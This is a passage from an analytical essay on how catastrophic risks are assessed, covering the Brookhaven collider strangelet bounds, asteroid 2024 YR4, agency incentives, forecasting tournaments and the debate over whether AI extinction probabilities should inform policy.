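The answer depends heavily on which natural collisions are similar enough to count. Iron is common in cosmic rays and gold is very rare, and high-energy nuclei are rarer than low-energy ones.

| Natural collisions used | Ten-year bound, 1999 | Ten-year bound, 2000 | Yearly bound, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
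| Iron on iron, energy of older accelerators | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 500 billion |
| Gold on iron, energy of older accelerators | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| Iron on iron, energy of the new collider | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Gold on iron, energy of the new collider | none | none | none |
| Heavy nuclei meeting in space (CERN) | 1 in 50 million | unchanged | 1 in 500 million |

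Most of the ten-year figures come from *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003). Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, worked out what the panel's calculations implied and noted that the panel gained a factor of ten by refining them in 2000. Other published figures differ. Kent's journal article put the weakest 1999 bound at 1 in 5,000, which he corrected to 1 in 10,000 in 2015, after Johnson tried and failed to derive the figure. Parson reports yearly bounds of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500,000, which match the 1999 version, including Kent's mistake, and 1 in 500 billion, which matches the 2000 version. Parson also wrote that the panel had raised its middle bound tenfold between versions, when it had lowered it tenfold.

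These are upper limits, and the true risk could be zero. Each assumes a risk that would have produced one dangerous strangelet on the Moon on average, but even at that level of risk the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Being 95% sure would require tripling the bounds.

The argument from the Moon had a gap. Two beams meet head-on in a collider, so a strangelet might come out almost at rest, but one made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would fly into the soil so fast that it would break up. Dar and his colleagues at CERN therefore looked at cosmic rays that hit each other head-on in space. Any strangelets they made would drift into newly forming stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. But the panel pointed out that a strangelet that lasted more than a ten-millionth of a second, but decayed before a star could form around it, would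 be dangerous on Earth and leave no trace in space. The panel admitted that no wholly empirical bound is satisfactory if one insists on the worst assumptions throughout.

### Kent's criticism and the physicists' reply

In 1999 the panel said that the bounds Kent translated as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent replied that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 bound on the chance of destroying the Earth. After he wrote to the panel, it removed the phrase and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable.

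Dar and his colleagues had made a different mistake, concluding from a bound of 1 in 500 million a year that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as that bound, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. The panel had added in 1999 that CERN's bound was 100 million times lower than safety required, which implies that a risk of about one in five every year would be safe.

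Kent later guessed at the source of the confusion. The panel had shown that if the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon would have been exposed to at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets, so its survival would be practically impossible. That rules out near-certain disaster, but not a 1 in 10,000 chance of one. This looks like an honest mistake, but all these mistakes made the collider sound safer, and the people who wrote the reports had little reason to look for them.

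Kent judged the bounds by multiplying them by the six billion people then alive. CERN's main bound allows for an expected 120 deaths, and the panel's weakest bound from 2000 allows for 60,000. He doubted that any government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the CERN team, Alvaro de Rújula, called this multiplication "absurd". But Posner used the same calculation for asteroids, and British regulators were already applying strict limits to much smaller dangers. They tried to keep the yearly chance that a nuclear waste site would seriously harm the few people living near it below one in a million. Kent argued that this standard, applied to everyone on Earth, would require a yearly risk far below 1 in 1,000 trillion, which is much lower than any of the bounds.

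The astronomer Martin Rees wrote that the theorists "seemed to have aimed to reassure the public". The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero made much the same complaint, although he thought the risk was tiny.

The panel answered that the case for safety had never depended on the Moon. A catastrophe would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last, the lumps to have a negative charge, and the collider to produce one. Theory suggests that each condition is unlikely. Strangelets would be cold and the collisions extremely hot, so making one would be like "producing an ice cube in a furnace". Most models also predict that strangelets form more easily at lower energies, and *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) notes that searches at older machines in Brookhaven and at CERN had found none. Using a deliberately generous model, the panel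 put the chance of making a typical dangerous strangelet in ten years at 2 × 10⁻³⁵. As CERN prepared its larger collider, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) concluded that data from Brookhaven had strengthened the argument for safety.

Kent set the theory aside without disputing it. In another paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he argued that physicists normally ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right, but that even a one in a million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the Earth is at stake. We learn very little from a figure like 2 × 10⁻³⁵ if the model behind it has a far larger chance of being wrong.

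The panel was very probably right that the collider was safe, and it corrected its report when an outsider complained. The laboratory's behaviour is harder to defend. According to Kent, the government had approved the collider's start partly because of the first version, and he knew of no effort to seek approval again or to tell the public about the changes. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version. Kent had financial support from CERN, so a financial stake in particle physics need not stop someone from raising concerns. Because the panel had published its calculations, he could check them, much as Milgrom's buyer can check a salesman's facts.

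### How a small change reverses Posner's sum

Posner tried to work out whether the collider was worth the risk. He supposed that its research was worth $250 million a year, and that building and running it cost $1.7 billion in present value. Over ten years, at a discount rate of 3% a year, its benefits would exceed its costs by about $400 million. He then valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion, using his reduced value of $50,000 a life and doubling the number of deaths to allow for future generations. If the collider had a 1 in 10 million chance of destroying humanity each year, the expected loss over ten years would be about $500 million, making it a bad investment by about $100 million.

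Posner chose 1 in 10 million as a compromise between the two teams' bounds. Parson objected that anyone could make defensible changes to these numbers and reverse the conclusion. The table applies some of his changes and a few combinations of them.

| Assumptions | Expected loss | Net value of the collider |
|---|---|---|
| Posner's | $500 million | −$100 million |
| Research worth $200 million a year | $500 million | −$500 million |
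| CERN's bound of 1 in 500 million a year | $10 million | +$400 million |
| The panel's lowest bound | $10,000 | +$400 million |
| $2 million a life | $20 billion | −$20 billion |
| CERN's bound and $2 million a life | $400 million | about zero |

All these versions treat an upper limit on the risk as if it were the risk. Someone who trusted the panel's theory would put the expected loss at almost nothing, so only the value of the research would matter. Posner suspected that this value was also close to zero, since the research mainly satisfied scientists' curiosity. If so, the collider was a waste of money even if it was perfectly safe. Parson thought that such decisions really depend on whether people prefer caution or the bold pursuit of knowledge, and that the figures usually come afterwards.

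### Agencies that judge their own experiments

Johnson used the collider to make a more general argument about government agencies. American regulators often act against a private company when its product has a one in a million chance of killing a single person. An agency that runs its own experiments decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. This creates what economists call moral hazard, because the agency enjoys most of the benefits while the public bears most of the danger.

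Physicists live on Earth too, but they might sensibly accept a one in a million chance of dying for a great discovery, as mountaineers accept worse odds to climb. If they impose the same chance on six billion people, the expected number of deaths is 6,000. Johnson illustrates this with the astronaut Mike Mullane, who stayed on the shuttle's upper deck to watch the return to Earth when he was supposed to be sitting by the escape hatch, ready to help the crew get out. His four crewmates bore most of the added risk.

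An agency's interest in its own survival can also lead it to play down danger. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* found that NASA's wish to avoid delays had compromised safety. NASA feared that delays would help those who wanted to end the shuttle programme, and employees who understood this kept quiet. McCluskey expected the interest in survival to make a risk centre raise the alarm, but it had the opposite effect at NASA because the agency depended on launches.

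Johnson's other main case is Cassini, a probe that NASA launched towards Saturn in 1997 with 33 kilograms of plutonium-238 to power it. The probe was to pass within about 800 kilometres of the Earth in 1999 to pick up speed. If it burned up in the atmosphere, the plutonium would spread around the world and cause cancer in some of the people who breathed it in. NASA put the chance of this at less than one in a million and predicted about 5,000 deaths if it happened. Critics with scientific credentials predicted 200,000, a million or 40 million.

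NASA's figures implied 0.005 expected deaths. At the same odds of a crash, even a death toll of 40 million would raise that only to 40, so the probability mattered as much as the death toll. NASA had put the chance of a crash through software error at 3 in a trillion. Cassini passed safely in August 1999. A few weeks later NASA lost another probe, the Mars Climate Orbiter, which burned up because some of its software used English units where the rest used metric ones. That accident makes 3 in a trillion very hard to believe, though one failure on a different mission doesn't give the right odds for Cassini. If the true chance of a crash through any such error had been 1 in 1,000, NASA's own estimate of the death toll would imply five expected deaths.

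NASA's account of earlier accidents was also too positive. In 1964 a satellite carrying a kilogram of plutonium burned up on its way back to Earth, and researchers later found the plutonium in soil in both hemispheres. Johnson extrapolates from NASA's Cassini estimate that it may have caused about 150 deaths. NASA said in a 2012 fact sheet that in every accident the power system had "performed as it was designed". This is true, because engineers in 1964 intended the plutonium to scatter, but it is misleading, like the avalanche stories told to Benjamin Friedman's skier. Engineers did strengthen later systems in response to the accident, and two that fell into the sea came down intact.

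Opponents of both projects went to court and lost. A federal court in Hawaii ruled that it could check whether NASA had considered the environmental risks of Cassini, but could not second-guess the agency's expertise. A court in New York dismissed a suit against the collider on procedural grounds. Another law lets people sue the government for injuries, but only for compensation afterwards, which would be useless if the world had been destroyed. Splitting up the agencies has also had limited success. Congress separated most nuclear regulation from nuclear research in 1974, but left the research side, now the Department of Energy, largely to regulate itself. Proposals in the 1990s to bring in an outside regulator failed.

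Johnson wants courts to hear suits against agencies whose experiments plausibly threaten an irreversible catastrophe, and to judge the risk without deferring to the agency. A judge has no career in particle physics to protect. With the help of one good witness, a judge could also have found several of the mistakes Kent criticised, because recognising them required an understanding of probability, not physics. One was treating a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the world as acceptably low.

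It is less clear what the judge should do next. There is no agreed limit for such risks, and Kent's limit would stop almost any experiment whose safety rests on evidence from nature. Some physicists at CERN and Brookhaven favoured an "asteroid test", which would accept any risk below the roughly 1 in a billion yearly chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity. The collider passes that test on the panel's lowest bound but fails it on all the others, including CERN's. Kent disliked the test because the existence of an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding another. He proposed that a limit be agreed before anyone plans a particular experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment take part in the debate. That would suit a centre like Posner's, as long as it ran no experiments itself.

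### Sponsors who dislike the answer

An assessor with no stake in an experiment can still face pressure from the government that sponsors it. The Office of Technology Assessment advised the US Congress from 1972, under a board with equal numbers from both parties. In 1984 it published a paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary. The paper concluded that a near-perfect shield against nuclear missiles, which President Reagan was promoting at the time, was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office refused.

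Congress closed the office in 1995 by ending its funding of about $22 million a year. The Republicans, who had just won both houses, said that Congress should cut its own spending first and that other bodies could do the same work. Some of them had resented Carter's paper, but that was eleven years earlier, and a party that had promised cuts would have found the office easy to cut anyway. The closure is better evidence that an assessing body needs supporters in the legislature than that legislators punish such bodies for raising alarm.

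The removals of 2025 followed unwelcome assessments much more closely. In April the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. President Trump had claimed that it was to justify deporting people under a wartime law. The *New York Times* reported emails in which an aide to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, asked for the assessment to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against her or the president. In May Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence.

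In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two months earlier the agency had produced a preliminary assessment that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Trump had said the strikes obliterated it. The Pentagon gave no detailed reason for the removal, and officials cited a loss of confidence.

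The analysts had seen less danger from Venezuela than the president did, and more from Iran. If the assessments were the reason for the dismissals, the lesson for other analysts is to agree with the president, whether that means raising or lowering an estimate. This resembles what happened in Australia, where bureaus grew when their work suited the government of the day.

Also in August 2025, Gabbard announced large cuts to her office. They included closing the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*, a public forecast of the coming decades published every four years. Earlier editions had warned of a pandemic well before Covid-19. Gabbard's office said the draft of the next edition broke professional standards and served a political agenda. Outsiders could not judge that without seeing the draft. Whatever the motive, the closure removed one of the few official bodies whose job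 was to look beyond the next election. The failure to look that far ahead was the first cause of neglect on Posner's list.

### Scientists who avoid drama

Colleagues can discourage alarm even without pressure from a minister. Parson noted in 2007 that prominent scientists had urged more attention to abrupt climate change, such as the collapse of a major ice sheet, yet official assessments barely mentioned it. No risk assessment had tried to estimate its probability. In a 1995 study, a dozen eminent climate scientists had given such estimates, but anonymously.

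Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* that this caution is a bias. They found that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the research, had underestimated several effects of warming more often than it had overestimated them. They attributed this to scientists' ideals of restraint and moderation, which make a dramatic claim look less scientific than a mild one backed by the same evidence. In its 2007 report, for example, the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out any acceleration in the ice sheets' flow into the sea because scientists could not yet model it. The report stated the omission, but a planner who took 59 centimetres as the worst case would have been badly misled.

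Temperature forecasts give little support to the idea of a general bias towards caution. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global warming published between 1970 and 2007. After allowing for differences between assumed and actual emissions, they found that 14 matched the observed warming. The IPCC has also erred towards alarm, saying in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim it withdrew in 2010. The temperature results are compatible with what Brysse and colleagues found, because models predict average temperature best. Caution probably does most harm where models are weakest, which is in predicting the extremes that a catastrophic-risk centre would exist to study.

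### How often each pressure appears

Nobody seems to have counted how often officials press for alarm and how often for reassurance. There is direct evidence of pressure towards alarm in the accounts of the swine flu campaign and the emails about Venezuela, and of pressure towards reassurance in WHO's Ebola memos and the *Columbia* inquiry.

Whether the pressure is to exaggerate a danger or play it down depends largely on where the danger comes from. Governments tend to exaggerate the threat from an enemy they already want to act against, as with Iraq. An agency has more reason to play down the danger from its own rockets or experiments. A centre that reported on engineered pandemics could face both pressures, since its government might want to hear about foreign weapons but not about accidents in laboratories it funds.

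Unwarranted reassurance is probably more common than it appears from the surviving record. When WHO declared a pandemic that turned out to be mild, two official inquiries followed within two years. If the collider had carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of destroying the Earth and the panel had called it perfectly safe, the machine would still almost certainly have run for ten years without incident, and nobody would have had reason to open an inquiry.

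## Checking an assessment against events

Asteroid surveys look for a danger that may not arrive for thousands of years, but other astronomers can test their findings within days. The same orbit calculation that shows an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2032 also predicts where it will be next week, and any observatory with a large enough telescope can check. Nobody could test the Brookhaven panel's estimate that way, or most estimates of the risk from bioterrorism.

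### How an impact probability rises and falls

Astronomers photograph a new asteroid on several nights and measure its position against the stars. Each measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the data. A computer projects a large sample of those orbits forward under the gravity of the Sun and planets. The impact probability is the share that hit the Earth, with better-fitting orbits counting for more. After only a few nights, the range of possible paths is so wide that it can easily include the Earth, as EarthSky explains in its account of the asteroid 2024 YR4.

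Suppose measurements put an asteroid somewhere on a line 1.27 million kilometres long on the day it crosses the Earth's orbit, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it covers 1% of the line. Better measurements then cut the line to a third of its length. If the Earth is still on it, the probability of an impact triples to 3%, although the asteroid has not changed course. Further measurements will probably shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, and the probability will fall to zero.

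A rise like this doesn't mean the next estimate will be higher. The Earth has a one in three chance of staying on the shorter line, so an estimate of 1% becomes 3% a third of the time and zero otherwise, which averages 1%. Journalists mostly hear about the asteroids whose odds of impact went up.

NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) each run a system that calculates the chance that a newly found object will hit Earth. The two systems use separate software and publish their results, so a programming mistake in one would soon show up as a disagreement between them. Both use the same raw data, which observatories around the world send to a common clearing house. A bad measurement could therefore mislead both, but other observatories would usually correct it within a few nights.

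### The asteroid 2024 YR4

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late December 2024. The asteroid was about 60 metres across, large enough to destroy a city but not to threaten civilisation. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) reports that the International Asteroid Warning Network sent a formal warning to the United Nations' space office two days after the odds of an impact in December 2032 passed 1%. The network had never sent one before, though the procedure was more than ten years old.

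The estimated odds that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth kept rising as observations came in, reaching 3.1% at NASA and 2.8% at ESA on 18 February 2025. Within a week, new measurements had brought both estimates below 0.01%. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) describes it as briefly the most dangerous asteroid discovered in twenty years.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon after it faded from view. Most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to see it again, but a team found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might just be able to detect it. The telescope did, and in March NASA (2026) ruled out a collision with the Moon and said that the asteroid posed no significant risk to the Earth for the next century. NASA expects it to pass 21,200 kilometres from the Moon, while AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't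 Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) gives a distance of 22,900 kilometres, plus or minus 800. The difference is about the Moon's radius, so NASA probably measured from the surface and the other team from the centre.

The warning was a false alarm, but hardly anyone blamed the astronomers. They had put a number on the risk, said it would probably fall to zero, and explained why when it did. Nobody had chosen their warning threshold with this asteroid in mind, so no official had to weigh the embarrassment of a false alarm against that of a missed warning, as WHO's officials did over Ebola. About 99 in every 100 warnings issued at a probability of 1% should turn out to be false alarms.

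Such warnings will probably become more common. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) predicts that new observatories will find far more objects than existing ones do. Each new object may have a small estimated chance of impact for a few weeks, so the number of alarms can grow while the danger stays the same.

### A budget that grew as the known danger shrank

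Surveys can change the estimated risk from asteroids without changing the asteroids' orbits. Astronomers have now found more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, and none of them is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Almost all the remaining risk from asteroids of that size comes from the 5% not yet found. If these undiscovered asteroids are as likely to hit as the others once seemed, the estimated risk has fallen to a twentieth of what it was. The British figure that Posner used, 1 in 250,000 a year, would become 1 in 5 million.

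Over the same period, NASA increased its spending on planetary defence, which means finding dangerous asteroids and learning to deflect them. Dreier (2023), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew by More Than 4000%*, reports that this spending rose 42-fold in fifteen years, from $3.3 million to $137.8 million.

| Year | Approximate budget | What NASA was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | $4 million | Searching for asteroids over a kilometre wide |
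| 2009 | $4 million | Starting on asteroids over 140 metres wide |
| 2014 | $40 million | Expanding the search |
| 2019 | $150 million | Building DART, a spacecraft to test deflection |
| 2023 | $138 million | Developing NEO Surveyor, a telescope in space |

Astronomers ruled out one large asteroid after another as a threat, and the budget still grew. That should not have happened if an agency had to report growing danger to get more money. NASA even publicized an all-clear in its film *Planetary Defenders* (2026), which tells how astronomers took 2024 YR4 off the list of threats.

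Funding did not closely follow new findings either. In 2005, a year after the asteroid Apophis caused a scare, Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but provided no funds. Dreier's earlier article on the budget (2019) says that the survey got less than $4 million a year for the next five years. By January 2019 astronomers had found only 40% of these objects, and they have since found about 45%. Dreier's employer, the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, sums up the history in *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years* as "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding". SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG* attributes part of the growth before 2014 to President Obama's plan to send astronauts to an asteroid, which required NASA to find a suitable one.

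Incentives may still have played a part when the search moved to smaller asteroids, which are far more numerous and mostly undiscovered, as the survey of large ones neared completion. Benjamin Friedman would expect people whose task is nearly finished to look for another that needs the same skills. While NASA was building DART, SpaceNews reported that funding would probably fall once the spacecraft was finished, and that supporters hoped to prevent this with new missions. However, the new search was not invented to keep people busy, since Congress set the target and a 140-metre asteroid could devastate a region.

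The officials in charge had little to gain personally. The NASA Office of Inspector General reported that the programme had one full-time employee in 2014, when its budget was $40 million. Most of the money went to observatories and contractors, so almost all of the growth was in what Dunleavy called the programme budget, which he thought officials cared about less.

The original budget may also have been too small. If the surveys reduced Posner's expected loss to a twentieth, it is now about $600 million a year, and the 2023 budget was less than a quarter of that. The money is not secure either. Futurism reported a fall in the budget from $166 million to $138 million, and the White House's budget request for 2026 proposed ending a mission to study Apophis when it passes close to the Earth in 2029.

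An office that assesses asteroids can therefore prosper while reporting good news, as long as some asteroids have not been found. It gains from uncertainty, much as Parson said climate scientists do. But it can't prolong the uncertainty by not looking, because other astronomers would find the asteroids first.

### Why quiet years teach so little

Suppose one office says that an engineered pandemic has a 1% chance of ending civilisation each year, and another says 0.1%. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 0.99 on the first estimate and 0.999 on the second, so it favours the lower estimate by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. After *n* quiet years the factor is (0.999/0.99)^*n*. For someone who began with no preference to favour the lower estimate at odds of 20 to 1, this must equal 20:

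*n* = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.996/0.00905 ≈ 331 years.

After forty years without a catastrophe, a retiring official would have odds of only 1.4 to 1 in favour of the lower estimate. A president judging the offices after a four-year term would have odds of 1.04 to 1. Distinguishing a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year from one of 1 in a million would take about 333,000 years without a catastrophe. A catastrophe would give stronger evidence at once, favouring the higher estimate by ten to one, but it might leave no survivors to credit the office.

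A sponsor could learn faster by checking many estimates at once. If an office put a 1% yearly risk on each of 100 unrelated hazards, and the true figure for each was 0.1%, the sponsor would detect the overestimate within about three and a half years. With only the four dangers that Posner studied closely, the same check would take more than eighty years. Smaller events such as laboratory leaks are common enough to count, so a sponsor can check an office's estimate of how often they happen. Those counts would not test the office's estimate of how likely a leak is to end civilisation.

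Governments therefore cannot reward such a centre for being accurate about the catastrophe itself. They will promote its staff for other qualities, such as writing clearly, impressing colleagues or agreeing with the minister, and some of these may make their estimates less accurate.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Without a record of events, an assessor has to argue from theory, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when the calculated probability is tiny. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

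P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*).

If a report calculates a risk of 1 in a billion, that figure is only P(*X*|*A*), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times what the report calculated. Even if a report calls a catastrophe impossible, the risk from a flawed argument remains, and it can be large enough to worry about.

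Ord and his colleagues thought that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw was, if anything, optimistic. One analysis estimated that medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1% to 2% of the time, though a patient's life may depend on them.

"Probing the Improbable" splits an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations to judge how likely it is to be flawed. For an asteroid, the theory is gravity, the model lists the relevant bodies with their positions and speeds, and the calculation is the computation run on that model. If the chances that these are good enough are 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the chance that the whole argument holds is about 98.8%. Every new photograph of the asteroid tests all three together, but an argument about a danger that has never occurred can't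 be tested this way.

For ordinary risks, Ord and his colleagues accept the objection that uncertainty should be as likely to lower an estimate as to raise it. But when the calculated figure is 1 in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. They argue that a second, independent argument would help a great deal. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both will be flawed is one in a million, and the risk in the example drops back to about 2 in a billion. In practice, two arguments from the same field often share assumptions, so the gain is usually smaller.

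The formula is correct, but an alarmist office could use it to keep almost any hazard on its list, because nobody knows the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Raising that chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 raises the overall risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and no experiment would show which figure was right. A sponsor should ask the office to state its estimate of that chance separately and to say what evidence would change it.

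### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Events can test the people who estimate the risk of catastrophe, even if they cannot test the estimates themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were split roughly evenly between experts on dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They made forecasts alone and in teams, read each other's reasons, and tried to persuade each other.

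It was impossible to pay the forecasters for accuracy about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed a substitute, reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The idea is that people who know they will be judged against other careful forecasters do best by working out the most defensible answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that participants could also earn money by persuading others and correctly predicting smaller events on the way to a disaster.

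The median forecasts of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 were far apart. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The differences did not shrink much in four months of argument. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and even though they were offered money to persuade others. Participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. That is mild evidence for the lower figures if reciprocal scoring works, but the method also rewards people for repeating a mistake their group shares.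 In a government office full of worried people, it would reward high estimates.

The sample has weaknesses too. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are presumably less affected by the format, but nobody should put much weight on the difference between 0.38% and, say, 0.2%.

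By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than members of the public, but the average participant did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and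 600,000 among experts.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about extinction, so a sponsor could not have used the results to choose whose warnings to believe. More answers will be available in 2030, but the extinction forecasts will still be almost impossible to check. If humanity is still here in 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 1% estimate of extinction risk over the experts' 6% by only 0.99 to 0.94, or about 1.05 to 1. At that rate, reaching 20 to 1 would take about 4,500 years.

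Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the lack of feedback affected participants' answers. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, when events might soon have proved them wrong. They also overestimated how worried other people were. One would expect this if they were looking for evidence to confirm their fears, but also if the danger really is decades away.

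### Why a market on extinction cannot pay

McCluskey preferred prediction markets to a government centre. In such a market, people trade a contract that pays, for example, $1 if an event happens. A price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%. Traders who have a more accurate estimate can profit by correcting the price, and they have no reason to want a bigger budget for anyone.

A contract on human extinction would pay only when its owner was dead, so even someone certain of extinction would have no reason to buy it. Its price would be close to zero whatever the probability of extinction, and so couldn't be used to check an assessment.

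Traders who expect a disaster could instead take their money in advance. A sceptic pays a worried person $100 today, and the worried person repays it with interest if the world still exists in ten years. This is a loan, and someone who believes in a 1% yearly chance of extinction should be willing to pay about one percentage point more in interest. But the rates lenders charge routinely vary by much more than that, depending on how likely the borrower is to repay, so it would be hard to find the risk of extinction in the interest rate.

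Prediction markets would tend to ignore a disaster that kills everybody, because no trader would be left to collect. Contracts on disasters that leave survivors can pay out, but their prices are unreliable at low probabilities. Suppose a contract on a severe pandemic this year trades at 1 cent when the true probability is 0.1%. A trader who bets against it must put up 99 cents for an expected gain of 0.9 cents, a return of less than 1%. If a savings account pays 3%, traders have no financial reason to correct the price unless the market also pays interest on their stakes. Markets would therefore tend to overstate the probability of rare disasters. Prices are more reliable for likelier events, such as a new disease spreading to ten countries, and a risk centre could use those prices as an outside check on its own forecasts.

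### Whether governments should use the numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should disregard estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, 2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability from the record of similar events, from a theory, or from the forecaster's own success with other predictions, and they think all three fail for extinction from AI.

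Asteroids are an exception among catastrophic risks because past events help scientists estimate the danger. Thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls as size increases, so scientists can extrapolate to larger impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, people have pointed to the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution as precedents, but neither is much help in judging whether humans would lose control of a machine cleverer than they are.

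They also argue that a good record would not reveal a habit of exaggerating rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With a squared-error score like the one Jeffrey Friedman used for NATO officials, they calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

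That calculation is too pessimistic because it gives the two forecasters different questions, so luck in the questions obscures the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. About five of those 1,000 events would happen, while the exaggerating forecaster's figures would imply ten. A sponsor could run such a test on rare political or natural events, but it could not find 1,000 questions that resemble human extinction. The argument about similar events is therefore much stronger than the one about scoring.

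Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that one common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so forecasters who are unsure should guess high. This holds for disasters with survivors, but nobody would be left to impose the penalty after extinction, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would answer zero.

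The 2025 results weaken the case for trusting the superforecasters over the AI experts when only one group's numbers can be used. The superforecasters were no more accurate overall, and on four measures of AI progress they had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. Misjudging how fast AI improves is different from misjudging whether it will kill people, but it is a reason to have less confidence in the superforecasters' lower estimate of that risk.

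In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcast Doom Debates accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning in their essay. Bayesian reasoning treats a probability as a degree of belief that anyone can hold about any event. The criticism mostly misses the point, since Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by stopping companies from publishing their AI models, owes those people a reason they could not reasonably reject, and that a guess is not such a reason.

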